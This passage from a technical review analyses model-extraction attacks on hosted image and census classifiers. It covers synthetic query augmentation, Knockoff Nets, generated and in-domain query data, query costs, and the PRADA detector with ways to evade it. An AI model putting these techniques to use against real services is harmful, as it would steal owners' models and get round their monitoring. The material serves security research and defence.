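Synthetic queries greatly improved both attackers' surrogates. The attacker with MNIST seeds made almost all of its gains in the first four rounds, and the last 7,200 queries added less than a point. The handmade digits produced a worse surrogate, though it was still improving quickly when the experiment ended.

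The handmade set was also smaller, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The surrogate grown from MNIST seeds was 79.18% accurate after five rounds and 4,800 queries, well ahead of the one grown from handmade digits after 6,400 queries. Digits drawn on a trackpad probably differ from MNIST digits in stroke width and shape, and small changes to the pixels only partly make up for that.

The two surrogates differed by 14 points in accuracy but by less than 6 points in transfer, the share of adversarial examples that also fool the victim. When Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the MNIST-seeded surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the one seeded with handmade inputs.

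### Why a modest copy is enough to fool the victim

The attacker in these tests makes an adversarial example by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. The attack needs only a sign for each pixel from the surrogate, so a surrogate that misclassifies many images can still provide useful signs.

Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the victim's loss rises with pixel $i$, and let $s_i$ be the sign taken from the surrogate. For a small change, the victim's loss rises by about

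$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_i s_i = \varepsilon\,(A - B),$$

where $A$ adds up the sizes of $g_i$ for the pixels on which the two models agree about the sign, and $B$ does the same for the rest. The attack pushes the victim towards an error whenever $A$ exceeds $B$. If the models agree on pixels carrying 60% of the total, the attacker gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of the effect that the victim's own weights would give, and can compensate with a larger $\varepsilon$. The approximation is rough for changes as large as 0.3, but it shows why partial agreement can suffice.

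Papernot and colleagues compared the signs directly on MNIST. The surrogate's signs matched the victim's more often than chance on pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and the match rate rose as the attack went on.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how often its adversarial examples fool the victim. They found further support in a test with 43 kinds of German traffic sign. A surrogate grown from 500 seeds was 60.12% accurate, while two grown from 1,000 seeds reached 71.42%. Between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples fooled the victim, and those from the least accurate surrogate did so about as often as the others or more often.

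Their own comparison of nine surrogate architectures on MNIST suggests otherwise. The six surrogates with accuracy above 74% had transfer rates of 61% to 76%, and the three below 72% had rates of 43% to 54%. However, those three were the only ones without convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image, so the architecture may explain both the lower accuracy and the lower transfer rates.

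Very few queries can be enough when the victim is simple. With 100 seeds and 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%. The surrogate was a logistic regression, and Amazon's documentation later showed that the Amazon classifier was too.

All of these rates count any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign, has a harder task. *PRADA* ran the original attack against its own MNIST victims with 102,400 queries, and only 10.6% of the examples produced the chosen class.

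### Other ways to alter the seeds

*PRADA* also tests whether the method can produce better copies. It uses ten seeds per class (100 MNIST digits or 430 traffic signs) and about 102,000 queries for the digits and 110,000 for the signs. The victim models averaged 98% accuracy on digits and 95% on signs.

They first changed how the surrogate is trained. The original attack trains it briefly with fixed settings, but they used dropout and chose the learning rate and training length by testing combinations on held-out seeds.

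They then tried other ways to alter the images. One picks a random wrong class and moves the image towards it in several small steps, instead of taking one step away from the current class. *HODA* (2021) describes a similar attack that makes three such copies of each sample. Another of their methods, COLOR, does not use the surrogate and randomly brightens or darkens each colour channel of the whole image.

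| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original step, original training | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| Original step, better training | 96.0% | 39.6% |
| Small steps towards random classes, better training | 96.7% | 50.8% |
| Random colour shifts, better training | 88.9% | 63.9% |

The table measures agreement with the victim, averaged so that rare signs count as much as common ones; the paper does not report the surrogates' accuracy. On digits, the choice of step hardly matters. On traffic signs, better training more than doubled agreement without a new kind of query, which suggests that the original attack left much of the information in the victim's answers unused.

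The success of the colour shifts suggests that the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide to how real photographs vary. Photographs of signs differ greatly in brightness and contrast, and the researchers think random shifts helped cover differences missing from the seeds. The same shifts worked poorly for adversarial examples, since only about 10% of them produced the chosen class on traffic signs, compared with 76% for small steps towards random classes.

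The 16.9% agreement is hard to reconcile with the 71.42% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues reported on the same dataset. They had more than twice as many seeds, but their test may also have been easier. The dataset includes up to 30 successive photographs of the same physical sign, so a surrogate will look better than it is if the same signs appear in both the attacker's images and the test set. *PRADA* prevented this overlap and says the earlier experiment did not.

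The papers' results on step size also conflict. Papernot and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced transfer, in one case from 22.35% to 10.82%. In *PRADA*, larger steps improved both transfer and agreement on digits, but reduced agreement on traffic signs.

### What the seeds leave out

Many of the synthetic inputs can be duplicates, because in every round the attacker alters all the inputs in the set, including those already altered in earlier rounds. Suppose the signs $s$ for one seed and its copies never change. In the first round, the seed $x$ produces $x+\lambda s$. In the second, $x$ produces the same image again and $x+\lambda s$ produces $x+2\lambda s$. After $\rho$ rounds, the formula gives $2^{\rho}$ inputs from that seed, but only $\rho+1$ are different. For 150 seeds and six rounds, that would mean 1,050 different images instead of 9,600.

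Retraining the surrogate changes some of the signs, so a real attack does better than this, but the overlap still occurs. *PRADA* illustrates it with a small network trained on two-dimensional points, where the original step produced no new points after the first round. Small steps towards random classes spread the points more widely.

Even distinct synthetic images may add little information. Suppose all the sevens in the seed set lack a crossbar. The attacker brightens a pixel only when the surrogate's gradient has the right sign there, and nothing in the surrogate's training would make the gradient favour the pixels that form a crossbar. The attacker may make hundreds of altered sevens without learning how the victim classifies a crossed one, which a single query with a real crossed seven would show.

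The experiments in *PRADA* suggest how much more useful a real image is than a synthetic one. With better training and no synthetic queries, 50 real images per class gave 93% agreement on digits and 47% on traffic signs. The attacker who started with 430 real signs needed about 110,000 queries, generated by taking large steps towards random classes, to reach 47.6%. Adding 1,720 real photographs instead, for a total of 50 per class, would have given nearly the same result.

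Synthetic inputs can also introduce errors into the surrogate. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) reports that the altered images often cross a class boundary, so the victim misclassifies them and the surrogate learns the wrong label. This matters more to an attacker who wants accuracy than to one who wants fidelity to the victim.

### Regular spacing and detection

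The fixed step leaves a pattern in the queries. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by 0.1, the new image lies exactly

$$\sqrt{784}\times 0.1 = 2.8$$

from the image it came from, whatever digit it shows. Pixels that are already black or white may be unable to move, which shortens some of the distances, but many remain similar. Distances between images from honest customers vary much more smoothly.

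The detector proposed in *PRADA* checks each customer's queries for this pattern. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest stored query with the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances follow a bell curve and lower otherwise. It alerts the owner if the statistic falls below a chosen threshold.

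On digits, the detector caught the original attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic. On traffic signs, it caught the attack at about query 430, as the seeds ran out. An owner who cut off the attacker at detection would leave them with a surrogate little better than one trained on the seeds alone. These results used the strictest settings that raised no false alarms when the researchers simulated honest customers sending digits, traffic signs or random images.

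The attacker can hide the pattern in several ways. On traffic signs, queries made by taking large steps towards random classes escaped detection at lower thresholds. The owner could catch them by raising the threshold, but then a car sending successive photographs of one sign would also set off many alarms. The attacker can also add useless queries that make the distances look normal. The researchers estimated that hiding 1,600 queries to the digit classifier would take at least 14,274 extra ones, and they failed to construct suitable images themselves. Spreading the queries over many accounts is easier, because the detector examines each account separately.

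The detector also depends on the attacker using synthetic inputs, because ordinary photographs lack the artificial spacing it detects. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, tested it on an attacker who queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs, and it distinguished the attacker from honest customers no better than chance.

### From digits to photographs

Most of the method's successes involve handwritten digits, which are small, centred and similar to one another. *MAZE* (2020) reports that surrogates trained with the method reached only 0.13 of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs and 0.18 on photographs of house numbers. The house-number surrogates were therefore at most 18% accurate on a ten-class task, where guessing gives about 10%. Guo and colleagues obtained good copies of classifiers for digits and clothing, but their CIFAR-100 surrogates had about 0.05 of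 the victim's accuracy against every defence they tested.

Recent work still uses the method, mainly as an attack for testing defences. *DeepTracer* (2025), which studies watermarks for identifying stolen models, includes it with seeds from the victim's training set, and *RADEP* (2025) uses an enhanced version. Mei and colleagues left it out of their theft experiments because the copies it produces are too inaccurate.

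*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* is the most detailed recent test. The units in a spiking network communicate through brief on-off signals. The study's spiking networks turn each pixel into random signals, with brighter pixels producing more of them, so the same image can receive a different label when it is queried again. The researchers attacked both spiking and ordinary networks with the original step, the colour shifts and two methods that take several small steps. Each attack started with ten seeds per class and could make up to 102,400 queries, which returned only hard labels.

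| Dataset | Fidelity, ordinary victim | Fidelity, spiking victim |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 83.4–98.4% | 88.1–91.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 72.8–80.7% | 73.5–79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 22.6–30.7% | 26.9–38.2% |

The ranges cover the four attacks. Spiking networks gave little protection on normal test images. Adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class transferred to them less often, but mainly because the random labels had disrupted the surrogate's training. On MNIST, an attacker who sent each image five times and kept the most common label raised this kind of transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for an ordinary network. Because the repeats counted towards the query budget, this attacker could use at most 20,480 different images.

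Synthetic queries had rapidly diminishing returns in a separate run on MNIST. Against an ordinary victim, the original step raised fidelity from about 72% with the seeds alone to 89.8% after 800 queries. The remaining 101,600 queries added only 6.5 points.

On CIFAR-10, the same budget never produced a useful copy, even though the seeds came from the training set and could include images the victim had learned from. With the original step, the surrogate agreed with the ordinary victim on 24.4% of real photographs but 65.4% of random-noise images. This may be because the surrogate learned about unrealistic inputs from the altered photographs. The noise figure may also overstate how well the surrogate copied the victim, since a network can give most noise images the same few labels.

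Real photographs were much more useful. A surrogate that Mei and colleagues trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with no synthetic ones, reached 36.28% accuracy, and one trained on 5,000 reached 70.48%. The comparison is rough because their networks differed from those in the spiking study and they measured accuracy rather than fidelity, but an attacker with 100 photographs would probably do better to find 400 more than to make 102,300 queries with altered copies.

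## Collecting new data from the same domain

An attacker can collect the 400 extra photographs without access to the victim's own dataset. An attacker who knows that a service tells cats from trucks can take or download new pictures of cats and trucks. The service's answers include the class names, so the attacker can use them as search terms, resize the results and send them to the service. A search for "deer" will return some pictures of other things, but the attacker needn't sort them, because the victim labels every picture.

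Such queries are also hard to block. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor should not treat them as suspicious, because honest customers send the same kind of picture.

Researchers have nevertheless studied this attacker least, and the review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists only four such attacks among 47. One reason may be a shortage of ready-made test data. In *Man of Steal*, a thesis that reports the same experiments as *Attackers Can Do Better* in more detail, Oliynyk (2023) found only one in-domain dataset for CIFAR-10 in earlier work. That dataset, STL-10, shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so researchers who use it have to drop the tenth class from both datasets and can no longer compare their scores with other researchers' scores.

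### An experiment with equal budgets

Earlier comparisons also varied the amount of data along with the kind. The Copycat CNN attack sometimes did better with unrelated images than with in-domain ones, but it sent far more of the unrelated images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues therefore gave every attacker the same query budgets.

They trained three victims on CIFAR-10, all of which returned only hard labels:

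| Victim | Weights | Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | about 5 million | random | 91.76% |
| ResNet-34 | about 21 million | random | 93.61% |
| ResNet-34 | about 21 million | ImageNet weights | 97.14% |

They then attacked each victim in 180 ways, combining three surrogate architectures, three datasets, five query budgets and four ways of choosing the queries. The surrogates were a SimpleNet with random initial weights, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet.

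The attacker's original data were CIFAR-10 images, and the in-domain data came from CINIC-10. For the third dataset, the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate 5,000 pictures of each class.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates. The victim is the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, and the attacker picked the queries at random.

| Queries | Original | In-domain | Generated |
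|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The order was the same at every budget and for the other two victims. Fidelity and accuracy differed by at most half a point in the in-domain and generated columns. With 45,000 original images, the surrogate was more accurate than its victim but agreed with it on only 93.4% of test images. The extra accuracy probably came from the surrogate's ImageNet weights, which this victim did not have.

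### How many new images replace one original?

Reading across the table gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of real data. If $a_{\text{new}}(n)$ and $a_{\text{orig}}(n)$ are the accuracies that $n$ in-domain and $n$ original queries produce, the rate is

$$r = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{orig}}} \quad\text{where}\quad a_{\text{new}}(n_{\text{new}}) = a_{\text{orig}}(n_{\text{orig}}).$$

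At larger budgets, it takes about nine in-domain queries to match one original query: 45,000 in-domain queries give 89.4%, and 5,000 original ones give 89.1%. At smaller budgets the ratio is five to one, since 5,000 in-domain queries match 1,000 original ones. None of the quantities of generated images tested in the experiment matched even 1,000 original queries.

The number of in-domain queries needed to match one original query also depends on the victim. Against SimpleNet, 45,000 in-domain queries were as useful as slightly fewer than 5,000 original ones. Against the ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights, they were as useful as somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000.

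It depends even more on the surrogate. The SimpleNet surrogate, which had no pretrained weights, produced these results against the same victim as in the main table:

| Queries | Original | In-domain | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| 5,000 | 72.3% | 62.9% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| 20,000 | 85.2% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| 45,000 | 90.5% | 84.4% | 67.6% |

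Here 45,000 in-domain queries work almost as well as 20,000 original ones, and 20,000 in-domain queries work almost as well as 10,000 original ones. Matching the original queries therefore takes a little over twice as many in-domain ones.

At 45,000 queries, in-domain data trails original data by about six points in both tables, so it was no more useful in this second experiment. The exchange rate differs because the pretrained surrogate learns most from the first few thousand original images. Going from 5,000 to 45,000 of them adds only six points, so a six-point shortfall is equivalent to 40,000 queries. The SimpleNet surrogate gains 18 points over the same range, so the same shortfall is equivalent to far fewer queries. The accuracy gap is therefore a steadier measure of what the attacker loses than the exchange rate.

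The reported budgets also leave out some queries, as Oliynyk notes. An attacker needs labelled images that the surrogate does not train on, to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. The researchers set aside 5,000 images for this. Including them changes the comparison from 45,000 against 5,000 queries to 50,000 against 10,000, or five to one, and means that the attacks listed at 1,000 queries used 6,000.

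Those small attacks also benefited from training settings that Oliynyk chose using 45,000 queries to the SimpleNet victim, assuming they would suit smaller budgets too. An attacker with only 1,000 queries could not have found them that way. All three kinds of data had this advantage, so their ranking probably holds, but the scores at the top of the table are somewhat inflated.

Even if an attacker needs nine times as many queries with new images as with the victim's training images, the added cost is small. At Amazon's price of $0.001 per image, 45,000 queries cost $45 and 5,000 cost $5. For everyday objects, an attacker would usually find it easier to download another 40,000 photographs than to obtain 5,000 from the victim's training set.

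### Were the in-domain images new?

CINIC-10 is a risky choice for this experiment because it contains all of CIFAR-10. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, built it by adding 210,000 ImageNet photographs to the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They matched each class to ImageNet categories, shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and kept 21,000 per class. They divided the 270,000 images into three equal parts for training, validation and testing, each with 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The test part includes the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

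An attacker who drew 45,000 images at random from the training part would get about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Those alone would be enough for 92.0% accuracy, more than the in-domain attack achieved with its whole budget, so the comparison would be worthless.

Oliynyk removed the CIFAR-10 images and reports that 70,000 images remained in each part, as expected after taking 20,000 from 90,000. The removal is simple because Darlow and colleagues recorded each image's origin in its filename. Filtering by filename would miss a photograph that was collected independently for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but there is no sign that this happened often.

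A second overlap is that every in-domain image left after filtering comes from ImageNet, and the ResNet surrogates were pretrained on ImageNet. They may already have learned from some of the same photographs, at higher resolution and with correct labels. If this had helped much, the gap between in-domain and original data should have been smaller for the pretrained surrogate than for SimpleNet. It was smaller by one to three points at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but not at 1,000 or 45,000. The overlap therefore explains little of the in-domain result, although this check is rough because the two surrogates also differ in architecture.

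The original images also had an advantage because the victim had trained on them and labelled almost all of them correctly. The six-point gap is therefore measured against the best data an attacker could have.

### Judging the copy without the real test images

An attacker has to estimate how good the surrogate is using the images at hand. They can hold some back, query the victim with them and measure how often the surrogate agrees. This works well for an attacker with original data, whose held-back images resemble the task's images, but it gave misleading results for attackers without it. The next table shows the fidelity of the ResNet-18 surrogates on the attacker's own held-back images and on the CIFAR-10 test images.

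| Queries | In-domain, own images | In-domain, test images | Generated, own images | Generated, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 91.2% | 66.3% |
| 10,000 | 74.1% | 84.7% | 92.4% | 73.4% |
| 45,000 | 77.9% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 77.3% |

With 45,000 queries, the attacker with in-domain images would underestimate the copy by 12 points, and the attacker with generated images would overestimate it by 16.

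The cause is that the held-back images are harder to classify. Darlow and colleagues describe the ImageNet photographs as noisier than CIFAR-10 images and not always cropped or centred on the object, and the images labelled as deer include cows and goats. Two models that agree on most clear pictures will disagree more often on these. The Stable Diffusion pictures were easy to classify and similar to each other, so even a poor copy agreed with the victim on nearly all of them.

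Overestimating fidelity is the worse mistake. An attacker with generated images would estimate fidelity at 91% after 1,000 queries and might stop there, with a copy that agrees with the victim on only two-thirds of real inputs. More queries would seem pointless because the estimate rises by less than two points between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, while the true figure rises by 11. An attacker with in-domain images is more likely to waste money improving a copy that is already good enough.

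A few realistic images would correct the larger error. With 100 photographs like those that customers send, an estimate of 77% fidelity has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{100}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about four points, which is enough to reveal an overestimate of 16. An attacker with 100 original images and plenty of generated ones may get more from using the originals as a test than from adding them to the training data.

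### Complexity or realism?

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that query data more complex than the original data produce better surrogates than simpler data do. They judge complexity by comparing scores on the held-back images with scores on the test images. By this measure, CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10, and the generated set is less complex.

The experiment can't establish this, because it has only one dataset on each side. CINIC-10 consists of real photographs and the other set does not, but any other difference between the two could explain the 12-point gap at 45,000 queries.

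Some of the generated pictures were wrong. Oliynyk shows a deer with two heads, an "airplane" that is only the inside of a cabin, and a dog produced by the prompt "cat photo". Other requests for a cat returned a picture of a house. A picture of the wrong animal does no harm in itself, since the victim model would label the dog as a dog, but a picture of a house adds little to the surrogate's training.

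The researchers also deliberately reduced variety by prompting the generator to avoid blurred backgrounds, partial views, greyscale and pictures with several animals, all of which occur in real photographs. They added variety where they noticed it was missing, for example by asking for 30 kinds of bird and five colours of horse. They used a single prompt each for cats, dogs, deer and trucks.

Realistic-looking images were not enough. In a survey, Oliynyk showed 241 people ten pairs of images, each with one CIFAR-10 photograph and one generated image, and asked which was real. People who did not know CIFAR-10 averaged 4.72 correct answers out of 10, and people who knew it averaged 4.92, while guessing would average 5. The generated images were hand-picked, so the survey reflects the generator's best output rather than the images usually used to train the surrogate.

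Better labels do not explain the success of the in-domain images either. The victim agreed with the intended class on 91.4% of the generated images that the attacker held back. Its accuracy on the in-domain ones can be bounded from the published scores. With 45,000 queries, the surrogate was right on 71.02% of the held-back images, both models were right on 62.68%, and they agreed on 77.88%. The surrogate alone was therefore right on

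$$71.02 - 62.68 = 8.34\%.$$

The models disagreed on 22.12% of images, so the victim alone was right on at most

$$22.12 - 8.34 = 13.78\%.$$

The victim model's accuracy on the in-domain images was between 62.68% and 76.46% (62.68 + 13.78), so at least 23% of its labels counted as wrong. Some of these errors were mistakes in CINIC-10's own labels, such as a cow labeled "deer". A surrogate trained on the victim's labels still reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.1% for one trained on generated images whose labels were mostly correct.

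The choice of victim had a similar effect. The most accurate victim labelled the generated images best, at 96.8%, but 45,000 images with its labels produced the worst ResNet-18 surrogate, at 73.8%. The least accurate victim produced the best, at 78.9%. This may be because a victim's confident outputs on easy images reveal little about its boundary between classes such as cat and dog. Real photographs include enough ambiguous cases to reveal that boundary.

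To separate the effects of complexity and realism, an experimenter would need to query the victim with equal numbers of uncluttered real photographs and cluttered generated images. Until someone does this, the safer conclusion is that varied photographs from the victim's domain work well even when they are harder than the victim's own data.

### Choosing and altering the generated images

The remaining attacks tested whether better-chosen queries could make up for weaker data. In active learning, the attacker uses the current surrogate to pick the most informative images from a pool. In adversarial augmentation, the attacker changes images just enough to alter the surrogate's prediction and sends both versions to the victim. The researchers also combined the two methods. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates trained on generated images, again with the ResNet-34 trained from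 random weights as the victim.

| Queries | Random choice | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.1% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 72.8% | 70.8% | 74.3% |
| 10,000 | 73.7% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| 20,000 | 76.3% | 78.9% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| 45,000 | 77.1% | same as random | 78.0% | 77.4% |

At 45,000 queries the attacker sends every image in the pool, so active learning can't change which images are sent. It helps most at 10,000 queries, where it adds almost five points and gives a better result than 45,000 random queries.

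The gains were less reliable against the other victims. Active learning raised accuracy by one to five points against both victims at 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but lowered it in three of the four attacks with smaller budgets. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on so few images can't yet be used to identify other useful ones. Adversarial augmentation made the copies of SimpleNet worse at every budget.

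Many of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained one surrogate per configuration and some of the results are erratic. For instance, against the most accurate victim, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.0% when the number of random generated queries rose from 5,000 to 20,000.

The best score in the table, 78.9%, is below the 82.2% that 5,000 randomly chosen in-domain photographs gave. With in-domain images, the best selection method added at most about a point at any budget. Using in-domain photographs improved the copy more than careful selection from poorer images did.

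The generated images do compare well with older attacks that use no real photographs. To compare budgets, Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of images in the victim's training set, which they take as 50,000 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack with generated images, hard labels | Queries | Queries per training image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with active learning | 10,000 | 0.2 | 78.5% |
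| Earlier attack | 8 million | 160 | 84.5% |
| Earlier attack | 8 million | 160 | 87.9% |

The new attack loses six to nine points of accuracy but needs 800 times fewer queries. Earlier work often divided the number of queries by the number of weights in the victim instead. By that measure, stealing the ResNet-34 would look about four times as efficient as stealing SimpleNet with the same number of queries, but a network's size is a poor measure of how hard its task is. The new score is also imperfect, because it doesn't count the ImageNet photographs that the third victim was also trained on.

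The low query count depends heavily on pretrained weights. With 1,000 generated images, the ResNet-18 surrogate reached 66.1% accuracy but the SimpleNet surrogate reached only 24.4%, where guessing gives 10%. Stable Diffusion was also trained on an enormous collection of real images. Oliynyk checked that this collection did not include the CIFAR-10 dataset, so the generator was not a direct source of the victim's data.

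### Made-up people and census records

Records of people's income, education and marital status are harder to find than photographs of cats, so an attacker might instead make up records using whatever is known about the population. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tested how much that knowledge helps the attack.

Their victim was a small neural network that used 11 attributes from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 84.7%. With each prediction, the service returned a counterfactual explanation, which is a slightly altered version of the person that would get the opposite prediction. For example, a woman predicted to earn less might learn that a doctorate and a large capital gain would change the result. Each query therefore gave the attacker two labelled examples, one on each side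 of the victim's decision boundary.

Aïvodji and colleagues compared three attackers:

- One knew the distribution and sent real records that the researchers had set aside from the same dataset, which makes them original data.
- One knew only how common each value of each attribute was, and drew every attribute separately.
- One knew nothing about the population and drew every attribute uniformly from its possible values.

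Drawing each attribute separately can produce people with implausible combinations of attributes, even when each value is plausible on its own. If 10% of a population are under 21 and 20% are divorced, separate draws would make 2% of the invented people both divorced and under 21, far more than in reality. Uniform draws are worse because they make rare values as common as ordinary ones.

The table gives fidelity followed by accuracy, averaged over ten attacks. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture, so it tried five architectures and kept the one with the highest fidelity.

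| Queries | Real records | Attributes drawn separately | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.3% / 81.1% | 86.2% / 79.5% | 82.0% / 75.5% |
| 250 | 92.4% / 83.2% | 90.0% / 81.8% | 84.3% / 77.4% |
| 500 | 93.6% / 83.5% | 92.1% / 83.1% | 85.8% / 78.8% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% / 83.9% | 93.0% / 83.4% | 85.8% / 78.8% |

Knowing how common each value is can be nearly as good as having real records. In this test, 500 synthetic records drawn from these frequencies gave about the same fidelity as 250 real ones. Uniform draws did much worse, and 1,000 of them fell short of 100 real records. Their accuracy is even less impressive than it looks, since a model that always predicted an income of $50,000 or less would score about 76%.

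An attacker could often get the necessary figures from published statistics, so this kind of attack may be practical where collecting individual records is not. But the evidence is limited, because Aïvodji and colleagues compared the three attackers on only this dataset, and the counterfactuals may have narrowed the gaps between them by supplying informative examples whatever queries the attacker sent.

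They also report that uniform draws with counterfactuals beat an ordinary attack that sent 8,059 real records and received only predictions. That attack reached 81.3% fidelity and 76.1% accuracy, little better than always answering "no". Its surrogate was probably badly trained, since other researchers have copied income classifiers with over 91% fidelity without explanations, as in the study of model multiplicity described earlier. The comparison among the three attackers does not depend on this attack.

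## Querying with unrelated public datasets

An attacker who doesn't know the victim model's task can't collect matching photographs or invent plausible records, but can still download a general collection, such as ImageNet or OpenImages (about nine million photographs from Flickr), and send part of it to the victim. Most of the pictures will be unrelated to that task. For example, a classifier with only bird classes has to label a sofa as some kind of bird. Attackers have nevertheless trained good copies on such wrong answers.

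### Learning about birds from pictures of furniture

An image classifier first turns a picture into features, which are numbers that measure properties such as colour, texture and shape. It then gives each class a score, usually a weighted sum of the features, and converts the scores into probabilities. A bird classifier applies the same weights to a picture of a stool as to one of a heron, so its output for the stool depends on what it learned from birds.

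Suppose a victim model classifies images as heron, robin or sparrow using two features, each between 0 and 1. The feature $t$ measures thin upright lines, and $r$ measures redness. The scores are $2t$ for heron, $2r$ for robin and always 1 for sparrow. The probability of each class is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of these values for all three classes.

| Photograph | $t$ | $r$ | Heron | Robin | Sparrow | Hard label |
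|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cushion | 0 | 0 | 21% | 21% | 58% | sparrow |
| Wooden stool | 1 | 0 | 67% | 9% | 24% | heron |
| Reddish stool | 1 | 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 21% | heron |
| Real robin | 0 | 1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | robin |

An attacker who queries with the three pieces of furniture and gets back hard labels never receives "robin", so the surrogate has no examples of that class. The two stools also get the same label, which hides the effect of the red paint.

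The soft labels show how each feature affects the predictions. The two stools differ only in redness, by half a unit, and the ratio of robin to sparrow probability rises from 0.37 for the wooden stool to 1 for the reddish one. Half a unit of redness thus multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a full unit multiplies it by 7.4. Comparing the cushion with the wooden stool similarly shows that thin lines make the heron label more likely. A surrogate that has learned both effects will label the real robin correctly, even though the attacker never sent a picture of a bird.

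The same reasoning works for any number of classes. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and constant in the score for class $j$, then

$$\log\frac{V(x)_j}{V(x)_k} = (w_j-w_k)\cdot\phi(x) + b_j-b_k .$$

Every soft label gives one such equation for each pair of classes. An attacker who knew the victim's $d$ features could work out all the differences in weights from $d+1$ sufficiently varied pictures. ResNet-34, the network in many of these experiments, has 512 features in its last layer, so 513 pictures would be enough. Real attacks need far more because the owner's training also changes the features, and the attacker can't see them. A hard label gives only inequalities, since it shows which class scored highest but not by how much.

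Real soft labels look much like those in the example. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) shows how a classifier of everyday objects labelled ImageNet photographs. The classifier gave one photograph probabilities of 46% for floppy disk, 18% for iPod and 6% for CD, although the attacker's data had no floppy-disk class. All three objects are small and flat, so the photograph probably showed a similar object.

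The attacker does not need the whole soft label. Against the same victim, copies trained on hard labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of copies trained on full probabilities. This ratio was 0.91 with only the two highest probabilities, 0.96 with the five highest, and 0.99 with every probability rounded to two decimal places.

### Four victims and 60,000 photographs

Orekondy and colleagues designed Knockoff Nets for an attacker who knows neither the victim's training data nor its architecture, and not even what its output classes mean. In the simplest version, the attacker draws queries at random from a large public collection, receives soft labels and starts the surrogate from ImageNet weights. (Another version learns which pictures to send.)

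The attack was tested on four victim models. Each was a ResNet-34 initialized with ImageNet weights, and the surrogate used the same architecture. The table gives accuracy on the victim's test images. The fourth column is for an attacker who queried the victim with its own training images, and the last two are for attackers who used 60,000 random images from a public dataset.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Own training images | ImageNet | OpenImages |
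|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| Bird species | 200 | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Retina scans | 5 | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

The copies made with public photographs were 0.81 to 0.96 times as accurate as their victims. On birds, a copy made with 60,000 ImageNet pictures came within about two points of one made with the 6,000 photographs that the victim had trained on. ImageNet is free to download, and the extra 54,000 queries would cost $54 at Amazon's current price.

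The gap between the two kinds of data was larger for everyday objects and indoor scenes. On everyday objects, a copy trained on the victim's 23,300 training images was more accurate than the victim. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to soft labels, which discourage a network from memorising its training examples.

The relative score flatters the attack on retina scans. Doctors grade these scans for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, and the test set had equal numbers of each grade, so guessing gives 20%. A guesser would therefore already have 0.34 of the victim's accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level $c$ from both accuracies:

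$$\frac{a_{\text{surrogate}}-c}{a_{\text{victim}}-c} = \frac{47.7-20}{58.1-20} = 0.73.$$

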